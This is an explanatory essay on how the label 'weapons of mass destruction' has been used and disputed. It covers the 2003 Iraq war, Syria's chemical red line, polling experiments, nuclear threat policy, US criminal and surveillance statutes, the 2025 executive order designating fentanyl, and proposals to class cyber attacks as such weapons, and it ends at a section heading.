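Resolution 687 banned nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from Iraq, so even one forgotten mustard gas shell would have been a legal breach. But the argument for invading was about urgency, which depended heavily on which type Iraq had.

The evidence for chemical weapons looked strongest. Iraqi forces had attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 with gas and ordinary munitions, killing up to 5,000 people. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier saying that Iraq had military plans to use chemical and biological weapons, some of which could be ready within 45 minutes of an order. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, pointed to missing shells and bombs capable of carrying chemical agents.

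Iraq had a history of making biological weapons, but there was little current evidence that it had them. In 1995, UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had built biological warheads for its missiles during the 1991 war. By 2003, Powell was speaking of surplus growth material that might be used to make biological agents. Cirincione later judged that Iraq might still have shells filled with anthrax.

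The nuclear evidence was the weakest. On the eve of the war, Bremer Mærli (2003) recalled that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had neutralised Iraq's programme by the end of 1998. American officials claimed that Iraq was reviving it, citing aluminium tubes and an attempt to buy uranium in Africa. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival and that the documents behind the uranium story were not authentic. According to *When WMD isn't WMD* (2005), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, most people who should have known expected to find some chemical and biological agents in Iraq, but there was no such agreement about a nuclear bomb.

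These differences shrank in speeches. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that the country could not wait for a smoking gun that might take the form of "a mushroom cloud". In March 2003 he warned that terrorists with "chemical, biological, or, one day, nuclear weapons" from Iraq could kill thousands or hundreds of thousands. By saying "one day", Bush conceded that Iraq had no bomb, yet he gave a single death toll for all three types. Reynolds (2003), in *Hazy WMD Definitions*, asked how undiscovered warheads or leftover growth material could, as Powell had said, put millions at risk.

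*Truth or Dare* (Perkovich 2004), a short article by one of the writers of a January 2004 Carnegie report, describes the report's findings on what had gone wrong in American intelligence and decision-making. Carnegie concluded that treating three threats as one had "distorted the cost-benefit analysis of the war", because neither Congress nor the Security Council asked where on the spectrum of threats Iraq's weapons lay. *Unravelling the Known Unknowns* (Isenberg and Davis 2004) examined Iraq's capabilities one type at a time, which governments might usefully have done before the invasion.

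Searchers found no stockpile of any type. In its September 2004 report, the Central Intelligence Agency said that single chemical or biological artillery rounds would not count as WMD because they could do only limited damage. Before the war, the government had used a type test, under which any banned weapon counted, but it adopted an effect test once it was searching.

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because everyone could agree on it. This supports critics of the label, since people with different worries could all agree on a phrase that covered them. But officials also made specific nuclear claims, and anyone who believed those about the tubes and the uranium could fear a bomb whatever the label. False evidence contributed more to the case for war than loose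 wording did. Enemark concludes only that a more careful description of the threat would have made the invasion harder to justify, and so less likely.

### Syria, 2012 to 2018

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons there would cross a red line. Kallenborn's *In Defense of ‘WMD’* cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 per cent of respondents favoured American military intervention. Support was 63 per cent if the Syrian government were to use chemical weapons on its own people, and 70 per cent if it were to lose control of its stockpile.

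On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The US government counted 1,429 dead, while other counts were in the hundreds. A month earlier, the UN secretary-general had said that the war had killed more than 100,000 people. Even by the US count, the worst gas attack of the war caused only between 1 and 2 percent of the deaths up to that point. Ordinary shells, bombs and bullets caused nearly all the rest.

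Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, then set the request aside when Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but not everything it had. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and President Donald Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airfield. A year later, after an attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck again. Each operation ended within a day, and the conventional bombing of towns continued.

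Critics of the red line can argue that Assad learned from it which ways of killing civilians would go unpunished. Its defenders can answer that stopping the whole war was never an option, since only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to intervene at all. The line led to the removal of a large arsenal that the Syrian government could otherwise have used. The death toll from gas may also be low partly because governments punish its use, in which case it is no argument for relaxing the rule.

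Syria is a poor example of confusion caused by the word "WMD", though, because Obama and the pollsters named chemical weapons. Holmes (2013), a former naval officer who had taught defence against such weapons, wrote that August that chemical arms did not deserve the larger label, but someone could fully agree and still support the strikes. The poll even suggests that people can want a war over gas without mistaking it for a nuclear weapon.

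### Experiments on weapons and words

The 2012 poll did not compare a gas attack with a conventional attack that killed as many people, so it can't show whether respondents reacted to the weapon or to the thought of a massacre. Researchers have since controlled for the number of deaths, but they asked about strikes by the respondents' own side, not by an enemy.

Herzog (2026), in *Too Brutal for War*, describes an experiment with an American sample. The researchers showed people descriptions of military strikes and randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success to measure each one's effect separately. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, more than 1,000 people took part, and the scenario was American support for Japan in a conflict with Russia or China. Casualties had the largest effect. Even with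 casualties and effectiveness held constant, people preferred cyber attacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) asked 2,350 Americans and Britons about nuclear and chemical strikes. Respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons more destructive but were more averse to using chemical ones. The two studies differ on which weapon people dislike most, perhaps because they used different scenarios. Some respondents may also be giving the answer they think they should. Researchers who questioned Americans indirectly found that between 10 and 17 per cent misstate their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly.

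None of these experiments isolates the effect of the label. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same attack, with the same number of dead, as a "chemical attack" to one group and as an "attack with a weapon of mass destruction" to another. The existing results do undermine the idea that the public thinks all these weapons are equally destructive, since people seem to know the difference and object to gas anyway.

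### The case for keeping the term

Kallenborn, a security consultant, defends the term "weapons of mass destruction" partly on its record. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. The history of those treaties makes it doubtful that the label caused this difference, and armies may have been more willing to give up gas than landmines because gas had proved a poor weapon.

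Kallenborn's better argument is that an open definition can cover new inventions. A list such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is precise, but it gives no reason why those four belong together, so it does not help decide whether a fifth should join them. Kallenborn's candidate is a swarm of armed drones that choose their own targets. Kallenborn sets a rough threshold of 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as a hand grenade, and argues that such a swarm could kill on a large scale and could not reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. If it counted as a weapon of mass destruction, the treaties on outer space and the seabed would ban it from both places. The open wording therefore has some legal value, although Kallenborn admits that the threshold is arbitrary and that an adversary might build a swarm of 999.

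Enemark would replace the phrase in those two treaties with "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". That would be clearer, but the treaties could no longer be read to cover swarms or radiological weapons.

Defenders of the WMD label can also argue that it helped to fund and organise defences. Air University (2013), the US Air Force's teaching institution, traces a series of American programmes under the label: a 1993 initiative to prepare the armed forces for chemical and biological attack, later programmes to respond to terrorism at home, and a national strategy under George W. Bush. Chemical defence is unglamorous, and being grouped with nuclear war may well have won it money. But in early 1998, when the United States came close to bombing Iraq over its chemical and biological programmes, Russia objected strongly. Panofsky complained that Washington was risking Russian approval of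 START II, a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals, to contain lesser weapons.

Some of the dispute over "weapons of mass destruction" is only about wording. Carus thinks it is probably too late to abandon the term, because it appears in treaties and has become part of American political speech. Enemark replies that governments quietly dropped "War on Terror", and that the 2010 US National Security Strategy used "weapons of mass destruction" six times and "WMD" not at all. Cirincione wanted to drop the term but still wanted Russia and the United States to destroy their chemical weapons at least as quickly. Where both sides would keep the same programmes and treaties, the choice of term matters little, but it matters a great deal if it changes how a government would respond to an attack.

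### Nuclear threats and the commitment trap

The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons, so it can't respond to a chemical or biological attack in kind. Since the 1991 Gulf War, its officials have hinted that it might respond with nuclear weapons, a policy known as "calculated ambiguity". India announced in 2003 that it might use nuclear weapons in reply to chemical or biological ones, and President Jacques Chirac of France hinted at the same in 2006.

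The United States has used the label "weapons of mass destruction" to describe when it might respond with nuclear weapons. In 1995 it repeated a promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had pledged not to acquire them, unless such a country attacked in alliance with a nuclear power. In 1996 it signed the protocols to a treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, then declared that the protocols would not limit its options if a treaty member attacked with "weapons of mass destruction". A single nerve-gas shell would meet that condition, while a conventional air raid that killed far more people would not.

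Sagan (2000) argues in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that such threats create a "commitment trap". A threat deters when the harm it threatens, multiplied by the chance that it will be carried out, exceeds what the attacker hopes to gain. An enemy can already estimate most of what affects that chance, including the interests at stake, the risk of counter-attack, the president's character and what other countries would tolerate. A new threat changes only how much the president's reputation would suffer from not following through, so it deters by making restraint more damaging to the president. In Sagan's words, it "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment".

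Suppose, for illustration, that without a threat of nuclear retaliation there is a 10 per cent chance that an enemy uses gas in a war, and a 1 per cent chance that the president would then respond with a nuclear weapon. The chance of nuclear use is one in a thousand. Now suppose the threat cuts the chance of a gas attack to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 20 per cent. Gas attacks are half as likely, but nuclear use is ten times as likely, at one in a hundred. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how much worse nuclear use is than a gas attack, which is hard to consider when both are called "WMD".

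Supporters of calculated ambiguity usually cite the Gulf War, in which Iraq had chemical and biological warheads but did not fire them. The head of Iraqi military intelligence later said that Iraq held back for fear of American nuclear weapons. Sagan doubts this explanation. President George H. W. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation in December 1990, and the Americans had also threatened to overthrow Saddam Hussein, who might have preferred to say that he was protecting his people from a nuclear attack rather than protecting himself. Bush's letter of January 1991 warned Iraq against using chemical or biological weapons, engaging in terrorism, and destroying Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq still ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields.

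Sagan also thinks that nuclear threats can cause the attacks they are meant to prevent. A leader who fears a sudden nuclear strike on the capital may let officers use chemical weapons without further orders. Saddam Hussein told visiting American senators in April 1990 that Iraqi commanders had such instructions in case an atomic bomb hit an Iraqi city. In January 1991 American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear. An Iraqi missile officer might have suspected the same thing and been less able to check.

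Sagan's remedy is to threaten certain and devastating conventional retaliation. Sagan admits that this gives up some deterrence, but was still arguing for the change in 2023 in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. Defenders of ambiguity reply that a country that has given up chemical and biological weapons needs every other means of discouraging their use. That reasoning doesn't depend on the label, and a government could make the same threats while naming each weapon separately. It would then have to explain why a chemical attack might warrant a nuclear response, which is harder than justifying one weapon of mass destruction as a response to another.

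The political scientist Susan Martin disputed the idea of the trap in an exchange with Sagan published as *Correspondence* (2001). She argued that a president who threatens terrible punishment and inflicts it by conventional means has kept the promise. An online experiment with 1,001 American adults supports this, at least as far as voters are concerned. Participants read about a crisis in which North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. The fictional president made no threat, an ambiguous one ("all military options will be on the table") or an explicitly nuclear one. North Korea then killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops on Okinawa, and the president responded with either conventional or nuclear weapons.

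After a conventional response, approval of the president did not differ significantly between people who had read the ambiguous threat and people who had read no threat, but it was significantly lower among those who had read an explicit nuclear threat. Among people who had read the ambiguous threat, approval was lower if the president used nuclear weapons than if the president did not. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear response. In a second, smaller experiment, people thought nuclear use was about as likely after the ambiguous threat as after the explicit one, which ruled out the explanation that they had missed the hint.

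So voters may not set the trap, but presidents can still believe they are in it, and allies and enemies are also watching. In September 1962 John F. Kennedy warned, in fairly vague terms, of grave consequences if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American aircraft photographed the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care."

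## Weapons of mass destruction in United States law: from pipe bombs to fentanyl

Diplomats and presidents have mostly used the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" for weapons that armies own, but in American criminal law it also covers a homemade pipe bomb. Section 2332a of Title 18, the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to use such a weapon, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one, against people or property in the United States or against an American abroad. The sentence can be any prison term up to life, or death if the weapon kills someone.

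The definition in the U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012) covers any "destructive device", any weapon "designed or intended to cause death or serious bodily injury" through toxic chemicals or their precursors (the ingredients for making them), any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, and any weapon designed to release dangerous radiation. It classifies weapons by type and, for chemical weapons, also by purpose. It sets no minimum number of victims.

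In 1994 Congress defined weapons of mass destruction, for the new offence, to include any "destructive device". It took the term from the gun laws, where it means bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and most guns with a bore wider than half an inch. Congress had drawn up that list in 1968 to control who could own such weapons. Every hand grenade therefore counts as a weapon of mass destruction under the new offence.

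On 19 April 1995, seven months after the law passed, Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City with a truckload of fertiliser explosive and killed 168 people. Prosecutors charged him with using a weapon of mass destruction, a description few people would dispute. They brought the same charge against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, who with his brother set off two pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people and injuring more than 260. They also brought it against Cesar Sayoc, who posted sixteen pipe bombs to critics of President Trump in 2018. None of the bombs exploded, but Sayoc pleaded guilty and was sentenced to twenty years in prison. The law's definition does not cover the rifles a gunman used to kill 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, because their barrels are too narrow.

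This mismatch does little damage because courts apply the label at trial, after the event. By then the judge who passes sentence knows how much harm the defendant did or meant to do, and can distinguish McVeigh, whom the government executed in 2001, from Sayoc. The label mainly gives federal prosecutors a serious charge for bombings, though it also puts a man with a pipe bomb in the same category as a state with a nuclear arsenal.

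In 1998 Congress passed Section 229 of Title 18 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and at the same time removed chemical weapons from Section 2332a, the statute on weapons of mass destruction. Until Congress put them back in 2004, prosecutors could use Section 2332a against someone with a pipe bomb but not against someone with sarin, who would have faced charges under Section 229.

### Statutes that count victims

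Congress has defined "weapon of mass destruction" differently for other purposes. Section 2302 of Title 50, part of a 1996 law that helps cities prepare for terrorist attacks, covers any weapon or device that is intended to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people", or is capable of doing so, through toxic chemicals, disease or radiation. Congress did not put a figure on "significant". It also left out explosives, although the Oklahoma City bombing had happened seventeen months earlier.

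The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a special court authorises wiretaps on foreign spies and terrorists, has a similar test in Section 1801(p) of Title 50, but adds explosives that could cause a "mass casualty incident". The test matters there because the U.S. Code classes a foreign group that spreads weapons of mass destruction as a "foreign power", which makes it a proper target for such wiretaps. Section 2902, which concerns the interception of shipments under the Proliferation Security Initiative, simply lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the materials for making them, whatever the scale of harm, and omits radiological weapons.

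Section 282 of Title 10 lets the armed forces help the Justice Department in an emergency involving a weapon of mass destruction, but does not define the term. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) infer that the criminal definition applies, because Section 282 refers to the enforcement of Section 2332a. The legislative history in the U.S. Code supports a different reading. Congress enacted Section 282 in a title of a 1996 act that contains its own definition, written to apply throughout that title. Under the criminal definition, a pipe bomb could in principle bring in soldiers, whereas the 1996 definition requires a chemical, germ or radiation source that could hurt many people.

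The table applies the four written definitions to two bombs and to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that doctors prescribe for severe pain and dealers sell illegally.

| Statute and its purpose | Pipe bomb | Oklahoma City truck bomb | Fentanyl sold as a drug | Fentanyl gas released in a theatre to kill the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a, prosecution | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
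| 50 U.S.C. 2302, preparedness | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| 50 U.S.C. 1801(p), surveillance | Only if it could cause mass casualties | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| 50 U.S.C. 2902, intercepting shipments | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

### The campaign to designate fentanyl

Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as strong as morphine, and dealers often mix it into other drugs without telling the buyer. In July 2018 the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate judged fentanyl "very likely a viable option" for a chemical attack by extremists or criminals. In February 2019 James McDonnell, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's new office for countering weapons of mass destruction, quoted that judgement in a memo to the department's secretary. *DHS is considering classifying fentanyl as a ‘weapon of mass destruction’* (Szoldra, 2019) made the memo public.

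McDonnell wanted his office to concentrate on quantities and configurations of fentanyl that could serve as mass-casualty weapons. He said its detection and seizure work would "tangentially benefit" the wider effort against opioids. But the memo also presented a designation as a way to disrupt the black market (CNN 2019). It used evidence about a possible gas attack to justify work on overdoses, a separate problem that affected different people.

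Specialists criticised the idea of designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. One member of the Pentagon's counter-WMD staff told Szoldra that it was like giving the party drug ecstasy the same label. A senior defence official said that making sarin or mustard gas would be far more feasible for an attacker, and that a terrorist who had fentanyl would do better to sell it and buy guns. Dan Kaszeta, an outside chemical defence expert, called the memo "an interdepartmental play for money". Spending on countering weapons of mass destruction had been falling, so his suspicion is reasonable, but that does not show that McDonnell was wrong about the risk. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and other agencies said they already had adequate tools, according to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, and the first Trump administration dropped the idea.

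Relatives of people who had died from fentanyl took up the idea of designating it a weapon of mass destruction. In July 2021 an advocacy group and former senior officials signed an open letter asking President Biden to do so by executive order. That December Biden instead declared a national emergency over international drug trafficking and authorised sanctions on foreign traffickers, without using the label. The Congressional Research Service's *Illicit Fentanyl and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) concluded that the executive branch did not appear to need a statutory designation to do more about fentanyl, whether as a drug or as a chemical weapon. The second Trump administration came close to announcing a designation in the spring of 2025 and then delayed it again.

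### Executive Order 14367

Trump signed the order on 15 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), describes illicit fentanyl as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and puts a lethal dose at two milligrams, equivalent to 10 to 15 grains of table salt. Its other reasons are that fentanyl sales fund the cartels' assassinations and armed conflicts, and that organised adversaries could use the drug as a weapon in large attacks. At the signing, Trump said that two to three hundred thousand people were dying every year, a figure that Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) called wildly inflated. The highest annual death toll had been about 74,000.

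The order covers fentanyl that people make, distribute, or hold with intent to make or distribute in breach of the drug laws, so it excludes hospital supplies. On its wording, it also excludes carfentanil, a chemical relative roughly a hundred times as strong, which US Army chemical defence experts have described as a potential warfare agent. The definition of illicit fentanyl refers only to fentanyl, and its relatives appear only in the definition of precursors. The omission of carfentanil suggests that chemical attack was not the order's main concern.

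The definition of precursors is looser, covering the "core" chemicals that create fentanyl and related drugs, "such as" piperidone and substances based on it. Brookings suggests that the drafters may have left the list open because traffickers change their recipes to escape controls. As a result, a chemical company in India or China cannot tell which of its products the US government might treat as part of a weapon of mass destruction.

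### Whether fentanyl is a weapon

The argument that the criminal statute covers fentanyl starts from the drug's toxicity. One kilogram contains about 500,000 two-milligram doses, and the lethal dose is of the same order of magnitude as a nerve agent's. Section 2332a covers toxic chemicals and their precursors and sets no minimum number of deaths, so if a pipe bomb qualifies, a deadlier substance might seem to qualify too.

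Del Terzo and Dunne find three obstacles in the statute's wording. The weapon must be "designed or intended" to cause death or serious injury, but chemists developed fentanyl as a painkiller, and dealers make and sell it as a drug. Dealers also have a commercial reason to keep customers alive, and although a dealer may be reckless about overdoses, recklessness is less than intent. Finally, the words "release, dissemination, or impact" suggest a substance spread among people, as Aum Shinrikyo spread sarin in the subway, and do not naturally describe pills that a buyer chooses to swallow. The crime is also to *use* a weapon of mass destruction, and on a literal reading the customer is the person who uses the fentanyl.

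Even before the order, Section 2332a covered mailing fentanyl powder to an official in the hope of killing them, or pumping it into a ventilation system. None of these obstacles prevents prosecution for those acts.

Section 229, the chemical weapons law, might suit a prosecutor better, because it uses the convention's general purpose criterion, and selling illegal drugs is almost certainly not a permitted purpose. But in 2014 the Supreme Court rejected a similarly literal reading. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had smeared toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under Section 229, and the Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A fentanyl dealer's lawyer would certainly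 cite the case. The prosecution could reply that the Court was protecting the states' power over local crime, whereas drug trafficking has long been a federal offence.

Under the statutes that define these weapons by the number of victims, the capability to hurt many people is enough, and intent is not required. A large shipment of fentanyl arguably has that capability, even if it ends up as thousands of separate sales. Yet counting doses exaggerates what a shipment can do. In the 1993 estimates of missile attacks, 300 kilograms of sarin, nominally hundreds of millions of lethal doses, would kill 60 to 200 people. Fentanyl powder does not readily stay in the air, and little of it passes through the skin, so toxicologists consider the danger to police officers who handle it extremely low. Someone has to turn the powder into a fine aerosol before it can kill a crowd, and a statute that covers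 a "weapon or device" arguably requires that step.

In October 2002, Russian forces released an aerosol of fentanyl derivatives into a Moscow theatre to knock out Chechen gunmen who were holding hundreds of people hostage. The gas killed more than 120 of the hostages. The episode shows that a mass-casualty attack with these drugs is possible in a closed building, but it does not support treating street sales as attacks.

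Supporters of the designation can also cite total deaths. Synthetic opioids killed almost a quarter of a million Americans from 2021 to 2023, and in 2022 a commission set up by Congress called them a "slow-motion weapon of mass destruction". But a standard based on total deaths would also cover handguns, which Americans use in many thousands of killings a year. Before the order appeared, Al Mauroni, a retired official with forty years' experience of countering weapons of mass destruction, proposed a stricter test at the Modern War Institute, under which a weapon should be able to cause mass casualties at one moment in one place. That test excludes fentanyl as dealers sell it, but it also excludes most pipe bombs, so Mauroni's objection applies to much of the existing criminal law.

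### What the order can change

An executive order cannot amend a statute, as the Supreme Court settled in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Trump's order therefore does not change any statutory definition, and its closing provisions limit officials to existing law and available money. Within those limits, a president can tell agencies what to work on and how to interpret their powers, and each of the order's five directions does one or both.

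The order directs the attorney general to pursue fentanyl cases immediately, with heavier sentences where appropriate. Prosecutors could already do that. Under the ordinary drug laws, a dealer whose fentanyl kills a customer faces between twenty years and life. A charge under Section 2332a would add the possibility of a death sentence and make it easier to prosecute a dealer's helpers for supporting terrorism, but only if a court accepted that fentanyl is a weapon. The judge would not have to defer to the order on that question.

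The secretaries of state and the treasury are to act against traffickers' assets and banks. Biden's 2021 order already allowed the Treasury to freeze foreign traffickers' property, and the drug laws let the government confiscate the proceeds of dealing. Del Terzo and Dunne see a real gain in forfeiture under the terrorism laws, where the government only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Those laws reach all the assets of a person who plans or commits a federal crime of terrorism, including property with no link to drugs. Forfeiture under these laws is the most valuable new tool supporters can point to, but it too depends on a court agreeing that trafficking is a weapons offence.

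The defence secretary and the attorney general are to decide whether fentanyl warrants military resources under Section 282. Del Terzo and Dunne warn that this could open a way around the Posse Comitatus Act, the 1878 law that keeps the army out of ordinary policing. Section 282 applies only if civilian expertise is not readily available, the military's special skills are necessary to counter the weapon, and law enforcement would be seriously impaired without them. Soldiers may not make arrests or search for evidence unless somebody's life is in immediate danger and the police cannot act. Street dealing, which police officers investigate every day, seems unlikely to meet these conditions. However, the two officials whom Trump told to consider the matter would also decide whether an emergency exists, and nobody else has to agree beforehand. The Pentagon also has an easier route under Section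 284 of the same title, which allows it to support other agencies' work against drugs on request, without an emergency or a weapon of mass destruction.

The defence secretary is to add fentanyl to the armed forces' directives for chemical incidents at home. This direction suits the danger better than the others, because it treats fentanyl as an actual chemical weapon. The usual antidotes for nerve gas do not work on opioids, but naloxone does, and during the 2002 Moscow theatre siege the authorities did not tell doctors what the gas was. A president could have ordered the same revision without designating fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction.

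The homeland security secretary is to use intelligence on weapons proliferation to find smuggling networks, much as McDonnell proposed in 2019. It is uncertain whether the counter-WMD office may spend its resources this way, because the law that created it does not mention fentanyl. H.R. 128, a bill Representative Lauren Boebert introduced in 2025, would remove the doubt by requiring the department to treat fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction. Congress had already expanded surveillance law without using that label. In April 2024 it amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act so that "foreign intelligence information" includes information about the international production, distribution or financing of illicit synthetic drugs and opioids. Because the amendment covers these drugs directly, officials who rely on it do not need to argue that fentanyl is a weapon.

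### Leverage and its costs

Terrance Cole, the DEA's administrator, who was in the Oval Office when Trump signed the order, called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" in DEA's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*. A week later federal officials said they had "more tools", according to *DEA Signals Broader Crackdown After Trump Calls Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025). Before the order, the researcher Nicholas Dockery had argued that a designation would bring agencies together and strengthen cooperation with allies. Brookings was mostly critical but saw one possible benefit, that governments inspecting cargo under the Proliferation Security Initiative could also look for fentanyl precursors, which smugglers hide among legal goods.

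This part of the case is fairly strong, because a president's priorities influence investigators even when the law stays the same. But the DEA had reported during the first Trump administration that its tools were adequate, so it is unclear which cases it could not bring without the label.

Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) argued that overdoses need public health measures, and that the order could lead to militarised policing and abusive military action. Almost everything that keeps opioid users alive is medical, from naloxone to long-term methadone treatment, and none of the legal remedies for weapons of mass destruction provides such care. Brookings notes that the administration was cutting treatment funds at the same time.

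The label may also discourage people from calling 911 when a friend overdoses. Many dealers are users who share a contaminated supply with friends, and giving a friend a pill counts as distribution under federal law, so they may fear a weapons charge. That is plausible, but the order would only add to an existing fear of prosecution, because several states already let prosecutors bring homicide charges against a person who supplies a fatal dose.

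The cost to work on actual weapons of mass destruction is easier to estimate. Mauroni puts federal spending on countering them at about $10 billion a year, against a drug control budget of $44.5 billion for 2025. Diverting money from the smaller budget to the larger would help drug control only slightly and considerably weaken work on weapons of mass destruction. According to Mauroni, Pentagon officials redefined emerging infectious diseases as weapons of mass destruction between 2009 and 2012, and research money moved from chemical and biological defence to disease surveillance and treatments. No new funds came with the change, and the department cut or ended nearly two dozen defence programmes. Mauroni spent a career in the field that lost the money and is not a neutral witness, but a fixed budget that has to cover more threats leaves less for the existing ones.

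Without any court's approval, the label might have its greatest effect in foreign policy. In 2018 the executive branch carried out air strikes on Syria without seeking approval from Congress, citing the national interest in stopping chemical weapons and the limited scale of the fighting. A president could make a similar argument about a fentanyl laboratory in Mexico. But the military campaign against traffickers began before the order. American forces had been attacking alleged drug boats since September 2025, and Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025) reported the designation alongside their operations near Venezuela. Those attacks were a poor way to stop fentanyl, because most of the illicit supply reaches the United States from or through Mexico.

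The order's effects are hard to separate from those of the government's other actions. The government did not need the designation to seek long sentences under the drug laws, freeze bank accounts or sink boats at sea. Only a charge under Section 2332a, a forfeiture based on such a charge, or a deployment under Section 282 would depend on treating fentanyl as a weapon.

A fall in deaths would not by itself show that the order worked. Annual deaths had already dropped from nearly 74,000 in 2022 to about 52,000 in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended more than fourteen months before Trump signed it. Researchers offer several explanations for that decline, including wider distribution of naloxone, weaker street fentanyl and a shrinking number of people at risk, and all of these could keep reducing deaths in 2026. A rise would be just as hard to interpret, because the cuts to treatment could cause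 one even if police were seizing more fentanyl.

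## Cyber attacks as mass destruction

Cyber attacks are hard to classify as weapons of mass destruction because armies and spy agencies design them to do harm, but they have killed very few people. Fentanyl poses the opposite difficulty, since it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year but its sellers do not intend it as a weapon. American officers have still wondered for two decades whether some cyber attacks belong with nuclear and chemical weapons. In 2004 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, tried out the phrase "weapons of mass destruction or effect" in a footnote to their military strategy, to include attacks that disrupt a society without blowing anything up. The phrase did not catch on.

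The fullest argument for calling cyber attacks weapons of mass destruction comes from Hatch (2018), a US Air Force officer, in the *Journal of Strategic Security*. The Air Force's Center for Unconventional Weapons Studies had issued the article as a paper in December 2017. Most specialists had argued against the label. A 2009 RAND Corporation study concluded that strategic cyberwar "would annoy, but not disarm an adversary", and in 2014 two scholars at the US National Defense University found no advantage in the label.

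### The proposal

Hatch proposes to classify computer code as a weapon of mass destruction only if somebody designs it to cause mass casualties or mass destruction. Armed forces would remain free to use other code. Hatch's three conditions for what qualifies come from Al Mauroni, who later used one of them to argue that fentanyl is not a weapon of mass destruction.

For Mauroni, a weapon of mass destruction must be fundamentally designed as a weapon, be able to kill or injure more than a thousand people at a single time and place, and be treated as a special category by international conventions. The casualty figure comes from the US health department. It is high enough that the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo falls below it, in the band from 100 to 1,000 on Mauroni's scale of mass-casualty events.

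As evidence of design, Hatch cites Stuxnet, the code that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter's remark in 2016 that the United States was dropping "cyber bombs" on Islamic State. Stuxnet is good evidence, but the cyber bombs are not, since Hatch himself says they deleted propaganda and locked administrators out of their accounts.

Hatch relies on three hypothetical examples of casualties from the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*: a cyber operation that causes a nuclear plant to melt down, opens a dam above a populated area, or disables air traffic control so that aircraft crash. The aircraft crashes might be spread across a continent rather than happen in a single place.

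The requirement for an international convention is the hardest to meet, because no convention singles out cyber weapons. Hatch argues that UN discussions satisfy the spirit of the requirement, citing a 2013 report in which government experts agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. But that agreement places cyber operations under the ordinary rules rather than setting them apart.

Hatch expects the label mainly to strengthen deterrence. The United States would announce that it will respond to any cyber attack causing more than a thousand casualties once it has identified the attacker, a policy Hatch calls "Attributed Response Assured". Commanders would gain authority to respond to smaller attacks themselves. Ideally, the United Nations would declare attacks above that threshold unacceptable. If it did not, willing states could cooperate as they do in the Proliferation Security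 Initiative, the arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments. The Defense Department would also have to train for such attacks, and might buy equipment to a "cyber mission critical" standard, modelled on its rules for equipment that must survive chemical or nuclear attack.

Most of these measures need no new category. A president can announce a red line, and the Pentagon can train its staff and reject insecure drones, without calling anything a weapon of mass destruction. The label would mainly add money, attention and perhaps a taboo. Hatch worries that vague threats invite enemies to probe, but a fixed line carries a similar risk, because an enemy who knows that the response starts at a thousand casualties may conclude that causing nine hundred is safer.

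### Four attacks against the criteria

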